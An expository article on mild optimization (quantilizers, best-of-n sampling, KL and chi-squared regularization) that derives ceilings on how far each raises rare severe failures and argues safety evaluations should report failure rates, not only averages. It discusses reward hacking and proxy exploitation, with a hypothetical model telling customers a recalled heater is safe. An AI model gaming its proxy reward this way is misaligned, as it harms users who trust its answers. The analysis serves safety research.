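# Measuring rare severe failures, not only average reward, in mildly optimized AI systems

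## Mild optimization and the two ways of scoring it

Mild optimization, or soft optimization, is a family of methods for raising an AI system's score on an imperfect objective while keeping the system's behaviour close to a starting point that its designers trust. These methods are needed because it is hard to write down what people want. Designers usually settle for a score that tracks their wishes in ordinary cases, but a system that maximizes the score can end up far outside those cases, where the score may no longer track those wishes. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call this extremal Goodhart, after Charles Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities collapse under pressure. They warn that a score may look sound under weak optimization and then fail with little notice under strong optimization.

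Researchers can score a mildly optimized system by the average quality of its outputs or by how often those outputs do severe harm. The argument that mild optimization is safe concerns the frequency of severe harm, but experimenters have mostly published average quality, which is weak evidence about how often severe harm occurs.

### Three methods, one example

Suppose a shop that sells heaters and other appliances uses a language model to answer customers' emails. The shop wants replies that solve the customer's problem and put nobody in danger. This is the true reward, or what the designers want. Nobody can compute it for every email, so the shop trains a second model to predict the star rating a customer will give, and this prediction is the proxy reward. The 2026 paper *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* likewise assumes that a true reward exists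 but that designers can access it in practice only through a learned model. Because the true reward is unavailable, experimenters often choose one model as the gold reward model and treat its scores as the truth while they optimize against a weaker one.

A policy is a rule, possibly random, that turns a prompt (here, the customer's email) into an output. The shop's base policy is its language model after training on emails by experienced staff but before any optimization for ratings. Most of its replies are helpful, some are useless, and about one in 10,000 assures a customer that a recalled heater is safe to run. Customers like reassurance, so the rating model gives that reply five stars.

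A quantilizer ranks everything the base policy might write by proxy reward, then picks at random from the top fraction q, with the same relative probabilities as the base policy. With q = 0.1, the customer gets a random reply from the best tenth. With q = 1, the quantilizer behaves just like the base policy, and as q shrinks towards zero it approaches a plain maximizer. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. A reply to a reader in Forethought's newsletter calls how to train one an open problem.

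Best-of-n sampling is much easier to run. The model drafts n replies, the rating model scores them, and the shop sends the winner. This requires only the ability to draw samples, not access to the model's weights or the probabilities it assigns to replies. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies this setting. Best-of-ten resembles a 0.1-quantilizer, but the winning draft comes from the base policy's top tenth only about 65% of the time, and when it does, it is more likely to come from the upper half of that tenth.

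KL-regularized training changes the model itself. The shop trains it to maximize the predicted rating minus a penalty, a coefficient β times the KL divergence from the base policy. To compute that divergence, take the replies that the new model writes, work out how many times more likely each one is than it was under the base policy (the density ratio), and average the logarithms of those ratios. The result is in units called nats. The problem has a single best solution, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) calls the tilted policy:

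new probability ∝ base probability × exp(proxy reward / β)

With β = 1, the ratings multiply the probability of a five-star reply relative to a three-star reply by e², or about 7.4. Increasing β weakens the effect of the ratings and keeps the model closer to its starting point.

### The argument for safety

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the quantilizer in 2015. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), motivates it with the example of a system that is tasked with winning money on the stock market and gives no weight to whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead chooses from a distribution of actions weighted, for instance, by how likely a human is to perform them. Few humans trying to cure cancer would first give patients another fatal illness, so a quantilizer built on human behaviour is unlikely to choose that plan, even if a badly written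 objective scores it highly.

The reasoning does not require knowing which actions are dangerous. In the worst case for the shop's 0.1-quantilizer, every dangerous reply is in the top tenth of the ratings. Discarding the other nine tenths then raises the dangerous share from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Taylor showed that the expected harm from relying on a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from relying on the base distribution, and at most a hundred times for a 0.01-quantilizer. She also showed that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Abram Demski (2020) states the bound in terms of probability. If the trusted distribution's chance of catastrophe is less than c, the chance when sampling from its top fraction q is at most c/q.

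Harmful actions that are rare before optimization stay fairly rare after it. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though no particular apple is known to be safe.

The safety argument does not depend on the average quality of replies. The shop's quantilizer could satisfy the bound while sending dull replies, or while sending replies that are excellent on average but dangerous ten times as often as before optimization. Testing the argument therefore requires measuring how often dangerous replies occur before and after optimization.

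*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) gives a reason for the starting assumption that the base policy rarely does harmful things. It splits the true reward into an explicit part, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit part, which the designer left out. Carey argues that a teacher may forget to mention some possible failures but should not leave out the mistakes he or she makes often. The unmentioned failures should therefore be rare in the teacher's own demonstrations, which is all the argument requires.

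### Five numbers a tester could report

In the shop example, a helpful email reply is worth $5, a useless one is worth nothing, and a dangerous one causes $20,000 in damage. Out of 10,000 replies from the base policy, 8,999 are helpful, 1,000 are useless and one is dangerous.

| Quantity | Definition | The shop's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mean true reward | Average worth of a reply | about $2.50 |
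| Failure rate | Probability of harm above a stated severity, here $10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Quantile (5%) | Worth of the reply at the boundary of the worst 5% | $0 |
| Conditional value at risk, CVaR (5%) | Average worth within the worst 5% | −$40 |
| Expected cost | Probability of harm times its cost | $2 per reply |

The mean is the right measure when the shop can put a dollar value on every outcome, sends enough emails for gains and losses to even out, and can survive its worst day's losses. It is also the standard measure in research. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* scores a policy by its expected reward, and *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines reward hacking as the point past which further optimization lowers expected true reward while proxy reward keeps rising. By that definition, a method that makes typical replies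 better and dangerous replies more common is not reward hacking as long as expected true reward does not fall.

In fields such as medicine and finance, a good average may not be enough. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out that aggressively pursuing expected utility yields a high expected gain but also poor outcomes with significant probability, while refusing to act at all is safe but useless. CVaR suits a decision-maker between these extremes who can put a number on losses and cares how large the worst ones are. However, CVaR depends heavily on the fraction chosen. The shop's CVaR is −$40 over the worst 5% of replies and −$200 over the worst 1%, because the smaller fraction averages the one disaster with fewer other replies.

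Taylor's theorem limits expected cost, which is the right measure for deciding whether a system is worth running or insuring. But one $20,000 fire adds as much to expected cost as 20,000 one-dollar annoyances, so anyone who cares about the difference should also report the failure rate.

Some harms, such as a death or irreversible damage, have no agreed numerical cost. The mean, the expected cost and CVaR all require one, while a failure rate requires only a rule for which outcomes count as failures. Taylor's argument still holds for a failure rate, because a designer can assign a cost of 1 to every output that counts as a failure and 0 to the rest, and expected cost then equals the probability of failure.

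A quantile requires only a ranking of outcomes, as *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, a paper on health spending, notes about quantile utility in general. This is convenient for language models, because people often say which of two answers is better but not by how much. But a quantile doesn't reflect the severity of outcomes rarer than its own level. The shop's 5% quantile would be $0 whether the dangerous reply caused $20,000 in damage or destroyed the whole street. To capture that reply, the tester would have to report the quantile at one in 10,000, and a failure rate is easier to explain at that level.

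*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* observes that in many practical settings the true reward is binary, a pass or a fail. The mean is then the pass rate, and it gives the rate of severe failures only if "fail" means "severe harm". If the shop marks both useless and dangerous replies as fails, its failure rate is about 10%, and nearly all of those fails are useless replies.

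### Unusual prompts and unlucky samples

Two shops can have the same failure rate of one in 10,000 for different reasons. In the first, every email has the same small chance of getting a dangerous reply, so failures are rare because the model seldom samples one. In the second, the model replies safely unless a customer refers to the recalled heater by an old catalogue number. One email in 10,000 does so and always gets a dangerous reply, so the rarity comes from the prompt. The overall rate is the same for both shops because it averages the chance of failure across prompts, weighting each prompt by how often it arrives.

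Mild optimization affects the two shops differently. At the first, a 0.1-quantilizer can make the dangerous reply up to ten times as common, and Taylor's argument rules out a larger increase. At the second, the quantilizer has only dangerous replies to choose from when the catalogue number appears, so it neither helps nor hurts, and the tenfold cap is uninformative because a dangerous reply is already certain. The second shop's failure rate depends on the mix of emails. If a magazine prints the old number and ten times as many customers quote it, the rate rises tenfold even without any optimization. There are also intermediate cases, such as an odd prompt that gets a dangerous reply one time in ten from the base policy but could get one every time from a 0.1-quantilizer.

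Carey (2021), in *RyanCarey's Shortform*, applies this to language models in general. Because a model such as GPT-3 generates human-like text, one can regard it as a quantilizer over human writing, but its guarantee is very weak because its q equals the likelihood that a human would have written the prompt. A prompt selects a slice of all the text people might produce. If that slice is one part in 10,000, and one in 10,000 texts overall is harmful, then all the text in the slice could be harmful. A base policy that is trustworthy on average over prompts may therefore be untrustworthy on a particular prompt, even before any optimization.

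### Where trust and tolerance come from

The argument assumes a safe distribution and a level of risk that someone is willing to accept. Demski and Garrabrant question both. They ask where trusted distributions come from, how anyone would estimate the expected error under one, and how to choose the acceptable risk. They also object on practical grounds that raising the risk level seems to improve performance while the danger grows, until a failure that may be sudden. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt et al., 2017) had earlier left open whether a quantilizing agent could adapt its own threshold as it interacts with its environment.

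The usual proposal is to base the trusted distribution on human behavior. Carey thinks this could work for limited tasks if doing slightly better than a human is enough and humans convey everything important through the score or their demonstrations. He does not expect it to work for a fully general, autonomous task, because ordinary actions can have far-reaching effects that no demonstration reveals. MIRI's summary concedes a related weakness, that quantilizers do badly where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

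Demski later became more doubtful. *Recursive Quantilizers II* considers quantilizers that select the objective and the trusted distribution for further quantilizers. He suspects that the chance of catastrophe c would then exceed the fraction q needed to find anything useful, in which case the bound c/q is greater than one and gives no guarantee. A commenter on the post proposes sampling only small modifications of a system that is already aligned, which requires catastrophes to be rare only near that system. The commenter admits that nearness is hard to measure, since a single changed answer could lead to catastrophe later.

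Jeremy Gillen's *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023) gives the most developed reply about the risk level. Gillen proposes that the designer hold back some data on ordinary behaviour, measure the proxy's average error on it, add a margin for statistical error, and use the result to set the amount of optimization, rather than pick q by hand. A more accurate proxy can therefore be optimized more. The margin can be wide. Gillen cites a digit-recognition model with a theoretical error bound of about 16% and a true error nearer 1.8%.

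This improves on guessing, but it measures only the average error on ordinary actions. If the proxy makes a disastrous misjudgement on one action in 10,000, a held-out sample of 1,000 will miss it about nine times out of ten. The designer would need some other way to know how bad the unseen errors can be. A commenter on Gillen's post also observed that people will always be tempted to optimize a little more, and may learn where the threshold was only after crossing it. Gillen answered that he hoped people would be less tempted to adjust a value of q derived from theory than one somebody chose. Carey had ended his own assessment by saying that whether realistic tasks suit quantilization was mainly a question for experiments.

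## How far each method can raise the chance of a bad action

Optimization multiplies the probability of each output by its density ratio, so the new failure rate on a prompt is the sum, over all failing outputs, of base probability times density ratio. If the base policy's failure rate on that prompt is p and no density ratio exceeds M, the new failure rate is at most M × p. Quantilizers, best-of-n samplers and exact KL-regularized policies all have such an M. If a tester knows only a policy's KL divergence from the base policy, the tester has no such bound, and the policy's failure rate can be hundreds of times higher than it would be under those three methods at the same divergence.

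### Quantilizers, best-of-n and the tilted policy

For a quantilizer, M is 1/q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a short proof. Outputs above the cutoff had a total probability of about q under the base policy and now share a total of one, so each becomes 1/q times as likely. Outputs below the cutoff drop to zero. An output that straddles the cutoff gets the remaining probability, which is at most 1/q times what it had before. Since no failing output becomes more than 1/q times as likely, the total failure rate is at most p/q.

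Best-of-n sampling can return a failure only if at least one of the n drafts is a failure. All n drafts are safe with probability (1−p)ⁿ, so the failure rate is at most 1−(1−p)ⁿ, which is no more than np. The sampler reaches this maximum when the proxy reward ranks every failure above every safe output. For the appliance shop, best-of-ten can raise the rate of dangerous replies to just under one in 1,000, almost the same as the maximum for a 0.1-quantilizer.

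Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact probability of each output, assuming that no two outputs have the same proxy reward. Let F be the probability that a base-policy draft scores no higher than a given output, and F⁻ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of n drafts scores no higher than that output only if all n drafts do, which happens with probability Fⁿ. Subtracting the cases in which all n score strictly lower leaves

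probability under best-of-n = Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ

The base probability of the output is F − F⁻. Because F and F⁻ are at most one, Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ is at most n(F − F⁻). So M is n, and best-of-n limits every density ratio just as a quantilizer does.

The tilted policy is the exact solution to KL-regularized training. Its density ratio for an output is that output's factor, exp(proxy reward / β), divided by the average factor. If R is the gap between the highest and lowest possible proxy reward, no factor can be more than exp(R/β) times another, so none can be more than exp(R/β) times the average. The failure rate is therefore at most p × exp(R/β).

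The shop's ratings run from one to five stars, so R is 4. With β = 1, M is about 55 and the dangerous reply can reach at most 0.55% of emails. With β = 0.5, M is nearly 3,000 and the ceiling is about 30%. With β = 0.4, M is about 22,000 and the ceiling is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Halving β squares M, so a modest change to this training setting can eliminate the safety margin. If the reward model has no maximum score, R is infinite and the argument gives no ceiling for any β.

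*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak and Perez, 2022) shows that KL-regularized training approximates a Bayesian update in which the base policy is the prior and the reward supplies the evidence. This gives a slightly tighter ceiling on the chance of failure, because the evidence multiplies the odds of failure by at most exp(R/β), and odds always convert to a probability below one. At β = 0.5, the shop's ceiling is 23% instead of 30%. This ceiling is guaranteed only for the exact solution, and a real training run that ends at a different policy may exceed it.

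### When a tester knows only the KL divergence

In practice, a developer may have measured a trained model's KL divergence K from the base policy without knowing whether training found the exact solution. K still limits the failure rate, but much more weakly than it would for the exact solution.

To find the limit, sort all outputs into two bins, failures and everything else. Merging outputs into bins can only lower a KL divergence, because it throws away detail that distinguishes the two policies. If x is the failure rate after optimization, then

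x ln(x/p) + (1−x) ln((1−x)/(1−p)) ≤ K

The left side is at least x ln(1/p) minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x, and that entropy is never more than ln 2. Rearranging gives a simple ceiling:

x ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

Under a KL limit, the ceiling on the chance of a bad action depends on the base policy's failure rate only through a logarithm, so cutting that rate tenfold barely lowers the ceiling. The same cut lowers the ceiling about tenfold for a quantilizer or a best-of-n sampler.

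Suppose the base policy fails once in a million outputs and the developer uses best-of-1,000. The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, ln n − (n−1)/n, gives 6.908 − 0.999, or 5.91 nats. Many papers had assumed this formula was exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper limit. With two equally likely outputs, for example, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula is accurate when every individual output is very improbable, as with long replies. By their bound, the error at n = 1,000 is at most 0.02 nats if no reply has a probability above one in 100 million.

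Best-of-1,000 therefore has a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats and fails at most 0.1% of the time. A different policy with the same divergence could produce one of the base policy's failures 47.8% of the time and one of its safe outputs the rest of the time. Each failure would then be about 478,000 times as likely as under the base policy, a log density ratio of 13.08, and each safe output 0.522 times as likely, a log density ratio of −0.65. Averaged over this policy's outputs, the log density ratio is 0.478 × 13.08 − 0.522 × 0.65, or 5.91 nats. Two policies with the same KL divergence from the same base policy can therefore have failure rates of 0.1% and 48%.

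The discrepancy arises because KL divergence is an average of log density ratios. A policy can have some very large ratios and still have a low average if its other ratios are low, because the logarithm shrinks the large ones. With best-of-1,000, no ratio can exceed 1,000.

A training process could have the 48% policy as its target. It is the exact tilted policy when β is about 0.29 and the proxy gives every failure five stars and everything else one star. Few reward models are that bad, but the KL figure alone is not enough to rule this case out.

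To get the guarantee of best-of-1,000 from a KL limit alone, a developer would have to hold the divergence to about 0.006 nats, a thousandth of what best-of-1,000 uses. Even a small divergence can allow a large increase in the chance of a rare failure. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) approximates the KL divergence from moving a small share α of outputs to one with base probability p as α ln(α/p). By that formula, raising a one-in-a-million failure to 1% of outputs takes only about 0.09 nats. The same approximation underlies the paper's result that a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence if reward errors are heavy-tailed.

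KL regularization keeps a rare failure rare only when K is small compared with ln(1/p), the KL divergence needed to fail every time. This qualifies a common reassurance, made in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), that KL regularization keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the base policy. For a one-in-a-million failure, ln(1/p) is 13.8 nats. In their own experiments, Cohen and colleagues gave a language model budgets of 10 and 20 nats per conversation. A budget of 10 nats would allow a policy that raises a one-in-a-million failure rate to 76%, and 20 nats would allow almost certain failure even if the base policy failed only twice in a billion conversations.

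KL divergence has an advantage over weaker measures, because a policy at finite KL divergence from the base policy can never produce an output that the base policy can never produce. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with a limit on total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any event. Under such a limit, a failure rate can rise from zero to the limit itself. They prove that a proxy maximizer under this constraint makes an action more likely only if that action is optimal for the proxy, which is the behaviour mild optimization is supposed to avoid.

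*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) bounds the chance that a model reproduces a protected work from its training data, relative to a "safe" model trained without that work. If no output is more than 2ᵏ times as likely as under the safe model, then no event, including copying, is more than 2ᵏ times as likely. This is the quantilizer bound with 1/q written as 2ᵏ.

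A similar result can be proved for KL divergence, with the extra assumption that the log density ratio stays close to its average except with some small probability δ, which is then added to the ceiling. Best-of-1,000 comes close to meeting this condition on the upper side, which is the side that matters, since its log ratio averages 5.9 and never exceeds 6.9. The 48% policy does not meet it, because its log ratio is either 13.1 or −0.65 and never near 5.9. A developer who wants to rely on a KL figure should therefore report the distribution of the log ratios as well as their average.

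### Chi-squared divergence as a middle course

Limiting every density ratio is hard during training, because one extreme output among billions can break the limit. Chi-squared divergence is a compromise. It is the average density ratio over the optimized policy's outputs, minus one. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, while chi-squared counts a huge ratio in full. In the 48% policy, a failing output counts as 13 in the KL average but about 478,000 in the chi-squared average.

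The failure ceiling follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits how strongly two varying quantities can move together. Chi-squared divergence also equals the variance of the density ratio under the base policy. The variance of a yes-or-no failure under the base policy is p(1−p). The increase in the failure rate is the covariance of the two, so it cannot exceed the square root of the product of their variances:

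x ≤ p + √(p(1−p) × χ²)

For small p, the highest possible failure rate is about p + √(p × χ²), where p is the original failure rate and χ² is the limit on chi-squared divergence. Best-of-1,000 has a chi-squared divergence of at most (n−1)²/(2n−1), or about 499. If p is one in a million, any policy within that limit fails at most 2.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% for best-of-1,000 itself. The limit excludes the policy that fails 48% of the time, which has a chi-squared divergence of about 228,000.

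The table compares the ceilings. The quantilizer has the same KL divergence as best-of-1,000, which puts q at 1/368.

| What the tester knows | Ceiling on the failure rate | Base policy fails once in a million | Base policy fails once in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 1/368 | p/q | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 2.7 billion |
| Best-of-1,000 | 1−(1−p)ⁿ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| Tilted policy, R/β = 4 | p × exp(R/β) | 1 in 18,000 | 1 in 18 billion |
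| Chi-squared divergence of 499 | p + √(p × χ²) | 1 in 45 | 1 in 45,000 |
| KL divergence of 5.91 nats | (K + ln 2)/ln(1/p) | 48% | 24% |

Making the base policy a million times safer lowers the chi-squared ceiling a thousandfold and only halves the KL ceiling.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend chi-squared divergence for a related reason. They call a score a proxy if it correlates with true reward over the base policy's behaviour, and they prove a lower limit on the gain in true reward from optimizing it. Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. Then

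gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1−r²) × χ²))

A better proxy has a smaller penalty and so allows more optimization. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy reward follows a bell curve. Best-of-ten raises the proxy by about 1.54 standard deviations, with a penalty of about 1.24, which guarantees a gain in true reward of about 0.37 standard deviations. By best-of-30, the penalty is larger than the proxy gain, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement, although there may well be one.

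This theorem and the experiments that accompany it concern average true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and insulin dosing, in a small grid world, and in a language model trained on human preferences. For the language model, the chi-squared penalty gave a median true reward of 16.94 over five runs, against 16.81 for the usual KL penalty, 16.37 for the base policy and 9.16 with no penalty. The KL runs also varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.27 against 0.07 for the chi-squared runs. This is modest evidence that the chi-squared penalty improves average reward. These figures don't show how often either model produced a severe failure.

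In the simulations, what the penalty compared often mattered more than which divergence it used. For insulin dosing, penalizing changes in the policy's actions did not improve on the base policy, because slightly lower doses added up to very different glucose levels. Penalizing changes in both the situations the policy reached and its actions there cut the loss by about a third, with either KL or chi-squared divergence. In the pandemic simulation, a KL penalty on situations did best, so chi-squared is not always better, even for average reward.

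In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) use chi-squared divergence to learn from a fixed set of human preferences. They argue that a KL penalty is too weak to stop a model from exploiting errors in a reward learned from too little data. Their central quantity, the coverage coefficient, is the average density ratio, which equals chi-squared divergence plus one. Their method changes only one line of Direct Preference Optimization, a popular technique that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. But the guarantee they prove is again about expected true reward.

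### When quantilization is the best strategy

A quantilizer's upper bound on failures holds for any proxy, however bad. But the guarantee makes the system less useful, so a designer still has to decide whether to use one. Carey formalizes this decision as what he calls a robust reward problem.

The problem has a set of possible actions and a distribution of demonstrated ones, and Carey splits the true reward into an explicit and an implicit part. The agent chooses a strategy without knowing the implicit part, and Carey scores the strategy by its average true reward in the worst case. The implicit part can be anything as long as the demonstrations are adequate, meaning that their average implicit reward is at least −k. The demonstrator therefore loses on average at most k per action through things the designer forgot to mention.

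What a strategy can guarantee depends on how good or bad the forgotten part of the reward can be. If it can be arbitrarily bad but never good, a q-quantilizer guarantees its average explicit reward minus k/q. Carey, following Taylor, shows that no other strategy with a largest density ratio of 1/q can guarantee more, because in the worst case all the hidden loss falls on the action with the largest ratio. A strategy has no guarantee if it ever takes an action that has zero probability under the demonstrations. If the forgotten part can also be good, up to a limit c, the quantilizer's guarantee falls by a further c(1−q)/q, since it may discard actions whose hidden benefits helped make the demonstrations adequate.

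This result gives the best strategy for a given q, but the designer still has to choose q. In the shop, if the explicit reward is what a reply appears to be worth, helpful and dangerous replies both count as $5, and the hidden loss is about $2 per reply.

| Strategy | Average explicit reward | Hidden loss, at worst | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy (q = 1) | $4.50 | $2.00 | $2.50 |
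| Quantilizer, q = 0.9 | $5.00 | $2.22 | $2.78 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | $5.00 | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | $5.00 | $20.00 | −$15.00 |

Discarding the useless tenth of replies is worth the extra risk. Once those are gone, every remaining reply already looks like a $5 reply, so a smaller q adds risk without any benefit. Quantilization helps only where the explicit reward rises fast enough to outweigh a hidden loss that grows as 1/q.

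If instead the hidden loss has a limit and hidden benefits do not, quantilization is the wrong choice. Taking the action with the highest explicit reward guarantees at least that reward minus the limit. Pure imitation guarantees at least the demonstrations' average explicit reward minus k. Carey proves that no strategy in between can guarantee more than the better of these two. A shop that sold only paperbacks, where the worst reply would cost a refund, would be in roughly this position. It could send the top-rated reply, or use the base policy unchanged if that had the higher guarantee.

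If the forgotten part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee. Every other strategy takes some action more often than the demonstrator did and another less often. The first action might be terrible and the second wonderful, in amounts that cancel out in the demonstrations. Departing from the demonstrations would then cause unlimited loss.

The ceiling of p/q on the failure rate holds in all three cases, because a failure rate measures only harms, not hidden benefits. A designer can therefore rely on the ceiling without knowing which case applies if the only goal is to keep a specific disaster rare, but not if the system must also do well overall. Carey concludes that the theory gives useful guarantees only when hidden benefits have a limit, though he thinks quantilization may help more widely in practice.

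### The ceilings need a reliable p

All of these ceilings are calculated from p, so they are wrong if p is wrong. Suppose a developer samples 10,000 outputs and sees no failures. The developer can conclude only that p is below about three in 10,000, at 95% confidence. Best-of-1,000 could then fail as often as 26% of the time. To support a ceiling of 0.1%, the developer would need about three million samples without a failure.

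The ceilings hold on average across many prompts, using the average p and divergence, as long as the mix of prompts stays the same, but we can sometimes learn very little from them about a particular prompt. Vyas and colleagues describe a user who pastes a protected text into the prompt and asks the model to print it. Even a model that never trained on the text will comply, so a limit relative to that model permits the copying. They regard this as reasonable for copyright, since a word processor would do the same. It is less reassuring for safety, because a dangerous answer is just as dangerous when the base policy would also have given it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) restates the copyright bound and proves that a model can satisfy the definition and still enable verbatim copying.

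Finally, p has to describe the model the optimizer starts from. A model that imitates careful humans may not fail as rarely as they do. Cohen and colleagues prove that a policy can stay very close to a good imitation even when its KL divergence from the person imitated is infinite.

### Why actual failure rates can be far lower

The ceilings assume the worst-case proxy, which ranks failures as high as possible. If the proxy is unrelated to failure, each of the three methods leaves the failure rate at p. If the proxy ranks failures low, optimization makes them rarer.

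The formula from Beirami and colleagues shows that the failure rate under best-of-n depends heavily on where the proxy reward ranks the failures. Suppose all of the base policy's failures sit at one point in that ranking. Best-of-1,000 then makes them nearly 1,000 times as common if they are at the top, and about 370 times as common if 0.1% of outputs outrank them. Their frequency stays the same if roughly 0.7% of outputs outrank them, and they become about 23 times less common if 1% do. A proxy that rates dangerous replies as good but not outstanding may therefore make best-of-1,000 safer than the base policy, but a small error in the proxy at the top of its range can reverse the effect.

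The tilted policy behaves similarly. Suppose the rating model gives the shop's dangerous reply five stars, helpful replies four and useless replies two. With β = 1, the dangerous reply becomes about three times as common, far below the ceiling of 55 times, because most other replies also score well and this limits the increase. The increase would approach the ceiling only if nearly all other replies earned one star.

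A real system can also exceed a ceiling if it departs from the method the ceiling describes. Carey notes that his quantilizers learned from sampled demonstrations, not the underlying distribution, and only approximated the top fraction they were meant to imitate. The theorem covers an exact quantilizer, but a neural network trained to copy the best tenth of a dataset may do things that appear nowhere in that tenth. Best-of-n has less of this problem because every output it returns is a draft from the base policy. If the drafts are independent, its ceiling of np holds for any reward model, and the main remaining uncertainty is the value of p.

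## How an average can look safe when the tail is not

A good average true reward can hide a dangerous failure rate for three reasons. A rare failure may barely change the average of a test sample. The scoring scale may not go low enough to reflect how bad a disaster is. And a policy can get an enormous average proxy reward from a tiny share of extreme outputs while its average true reward stays where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this last case catastrophic Goodhart.

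### Rare failures get lost in the noise

Suppose a developer tests a policy on 10,000 outputs, and a gold reward model scores them with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the sample's average and the true average, is 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Suppose also that one output in 10,000 is a severe failure with a score of −5. These failures lower the true average by 0.0001 × 5, or 0.0005, which is a twentieth of the standard error. To detect a shift of that size at two standard errors, the developer would need 16 million outputs.

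Someone counting these failures directly would find at least one in a sample of 30,000 outputs 95% of the time. Detecting them from the average score would take over 500 times as many outputs, because the average mixes the failures with the ordinary variation in all the other scores.

Successful optimization makes the problem worse. If it improves ordinary outputs by half a standard deviation and makes failures ten times as common, the extra failures lower the measured gain only from 0.5 to about 0.495, and the developer would report a clear success. Zhou (2026) observes in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* that almost every benchmark of language model safety or quality reports a mean.

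A developer who counts failures and finds none can still put an upper limit on the failure rate. If each output fails independently with probability p, all n outputs are safe with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1−p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1−p) is about −p, so at 95% confidence

upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the earlier figures come from it. With no failures, 10,000 outputs support an upper limit of three in 10,000 on the failure rate, and a limit of one in a million takes three million outputs. A single failure in n outputs raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the developer would then need about 4.7 million outputs, with no second failure, to support a limit of one in a million.

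The rule also assumes that the developer recognizes every failure. Nobody can read three million outputs, so an automatic grader has to check most of them. If the grader catches only half of the failures, three million clean results support a limit of two failures per million outputs instead of one. If it wrongly flags one safe output in 10,000, somebody has to check about 300 false alarms.

Clean results at one level of optimization are also weak evidence about a higher level. If the proxy's worst misjudgements all lie in the top 1/10,000 of its ranking, best-of-ten picks an output from that region 0.1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 does so 9.5% of the time. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that a defect in the top fraction δ of the ranking can change the average true reward of best-of-n by at most about n × δ times the range of the reward. The defect therefore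 barely affects that average until n approaches 1/δ. They conclude that no finite pool of samples can show that best-of-n will keep improving once n exceeds the size of the pool.

A developer could try to avoid these sample sizes by fitting a curve to the moderately bad outputs and extending it to the disastrous ones. Zhou tested part of this idea by estimating the tail index, a number that describes how slowly extreme values become rarer. It is positive for tails that fall off as a power of the value, zero for tails that fall off roughly exponentially, and negative for tails with a hard upper limit. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index for toxic outputs from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank from 0.28 to 0.009. The pilot data had passed a standard goodness-of-fit test even though the apparent effect was due to chance.

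### A scale with no room for disasters

The example so far understates how bad a severe failure can be, because a score of −5 is only five times as far below average as a poor answer's −1. In the appliance shop, a useless reply costs $5 relative to a helpful one, and a dangerous reply costs about $20,000, or 4,000 times as much. That figure is an assumption, but it is easy to imagine harms thousands of times worse than a poor answer.

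If the gold score kept this proportion, the failure would score −4,000. Failures at a rate of one in 10,000 would lower the average by 0.4 instead of 0.0005. Optimization that improved ordinary outputs by 0.5 and made failures ten times as common would move the average from about −0.4 to about −3.5. The new policy, which looked like a clear success on the old scale, would be much worse than the one it replaced.

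A realistic scale makes the true average meaningful but harder to measure. The standard deviation of the scores rises from 1 to about 40, so the standard error for 10,000 outputs is about 0.4. The developer may not notice, because 37% of samples of this size contain no failure. In those samples, the standard deviation still appears to be 1, so the developer would report an average near zero with a standard error of 0.01. The true average would be 40 of those standard errors below the reported one.

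Gold reward models understate how much worse disasters are than ordinary failures because of how they learn. Most learn from people's choices between pairs of answers, on the assumption that the gap between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the better answer. If people choose a safe reply over a dangerous one 999 times out of 1,000, the gap is ln 999, or 6.9 points. A harmless reply in the wrong language might lose to the safe reply just as often, and it would then get the same score as the dangerous one. If the odds were a million to one, the gap would still be only 13.8 points.

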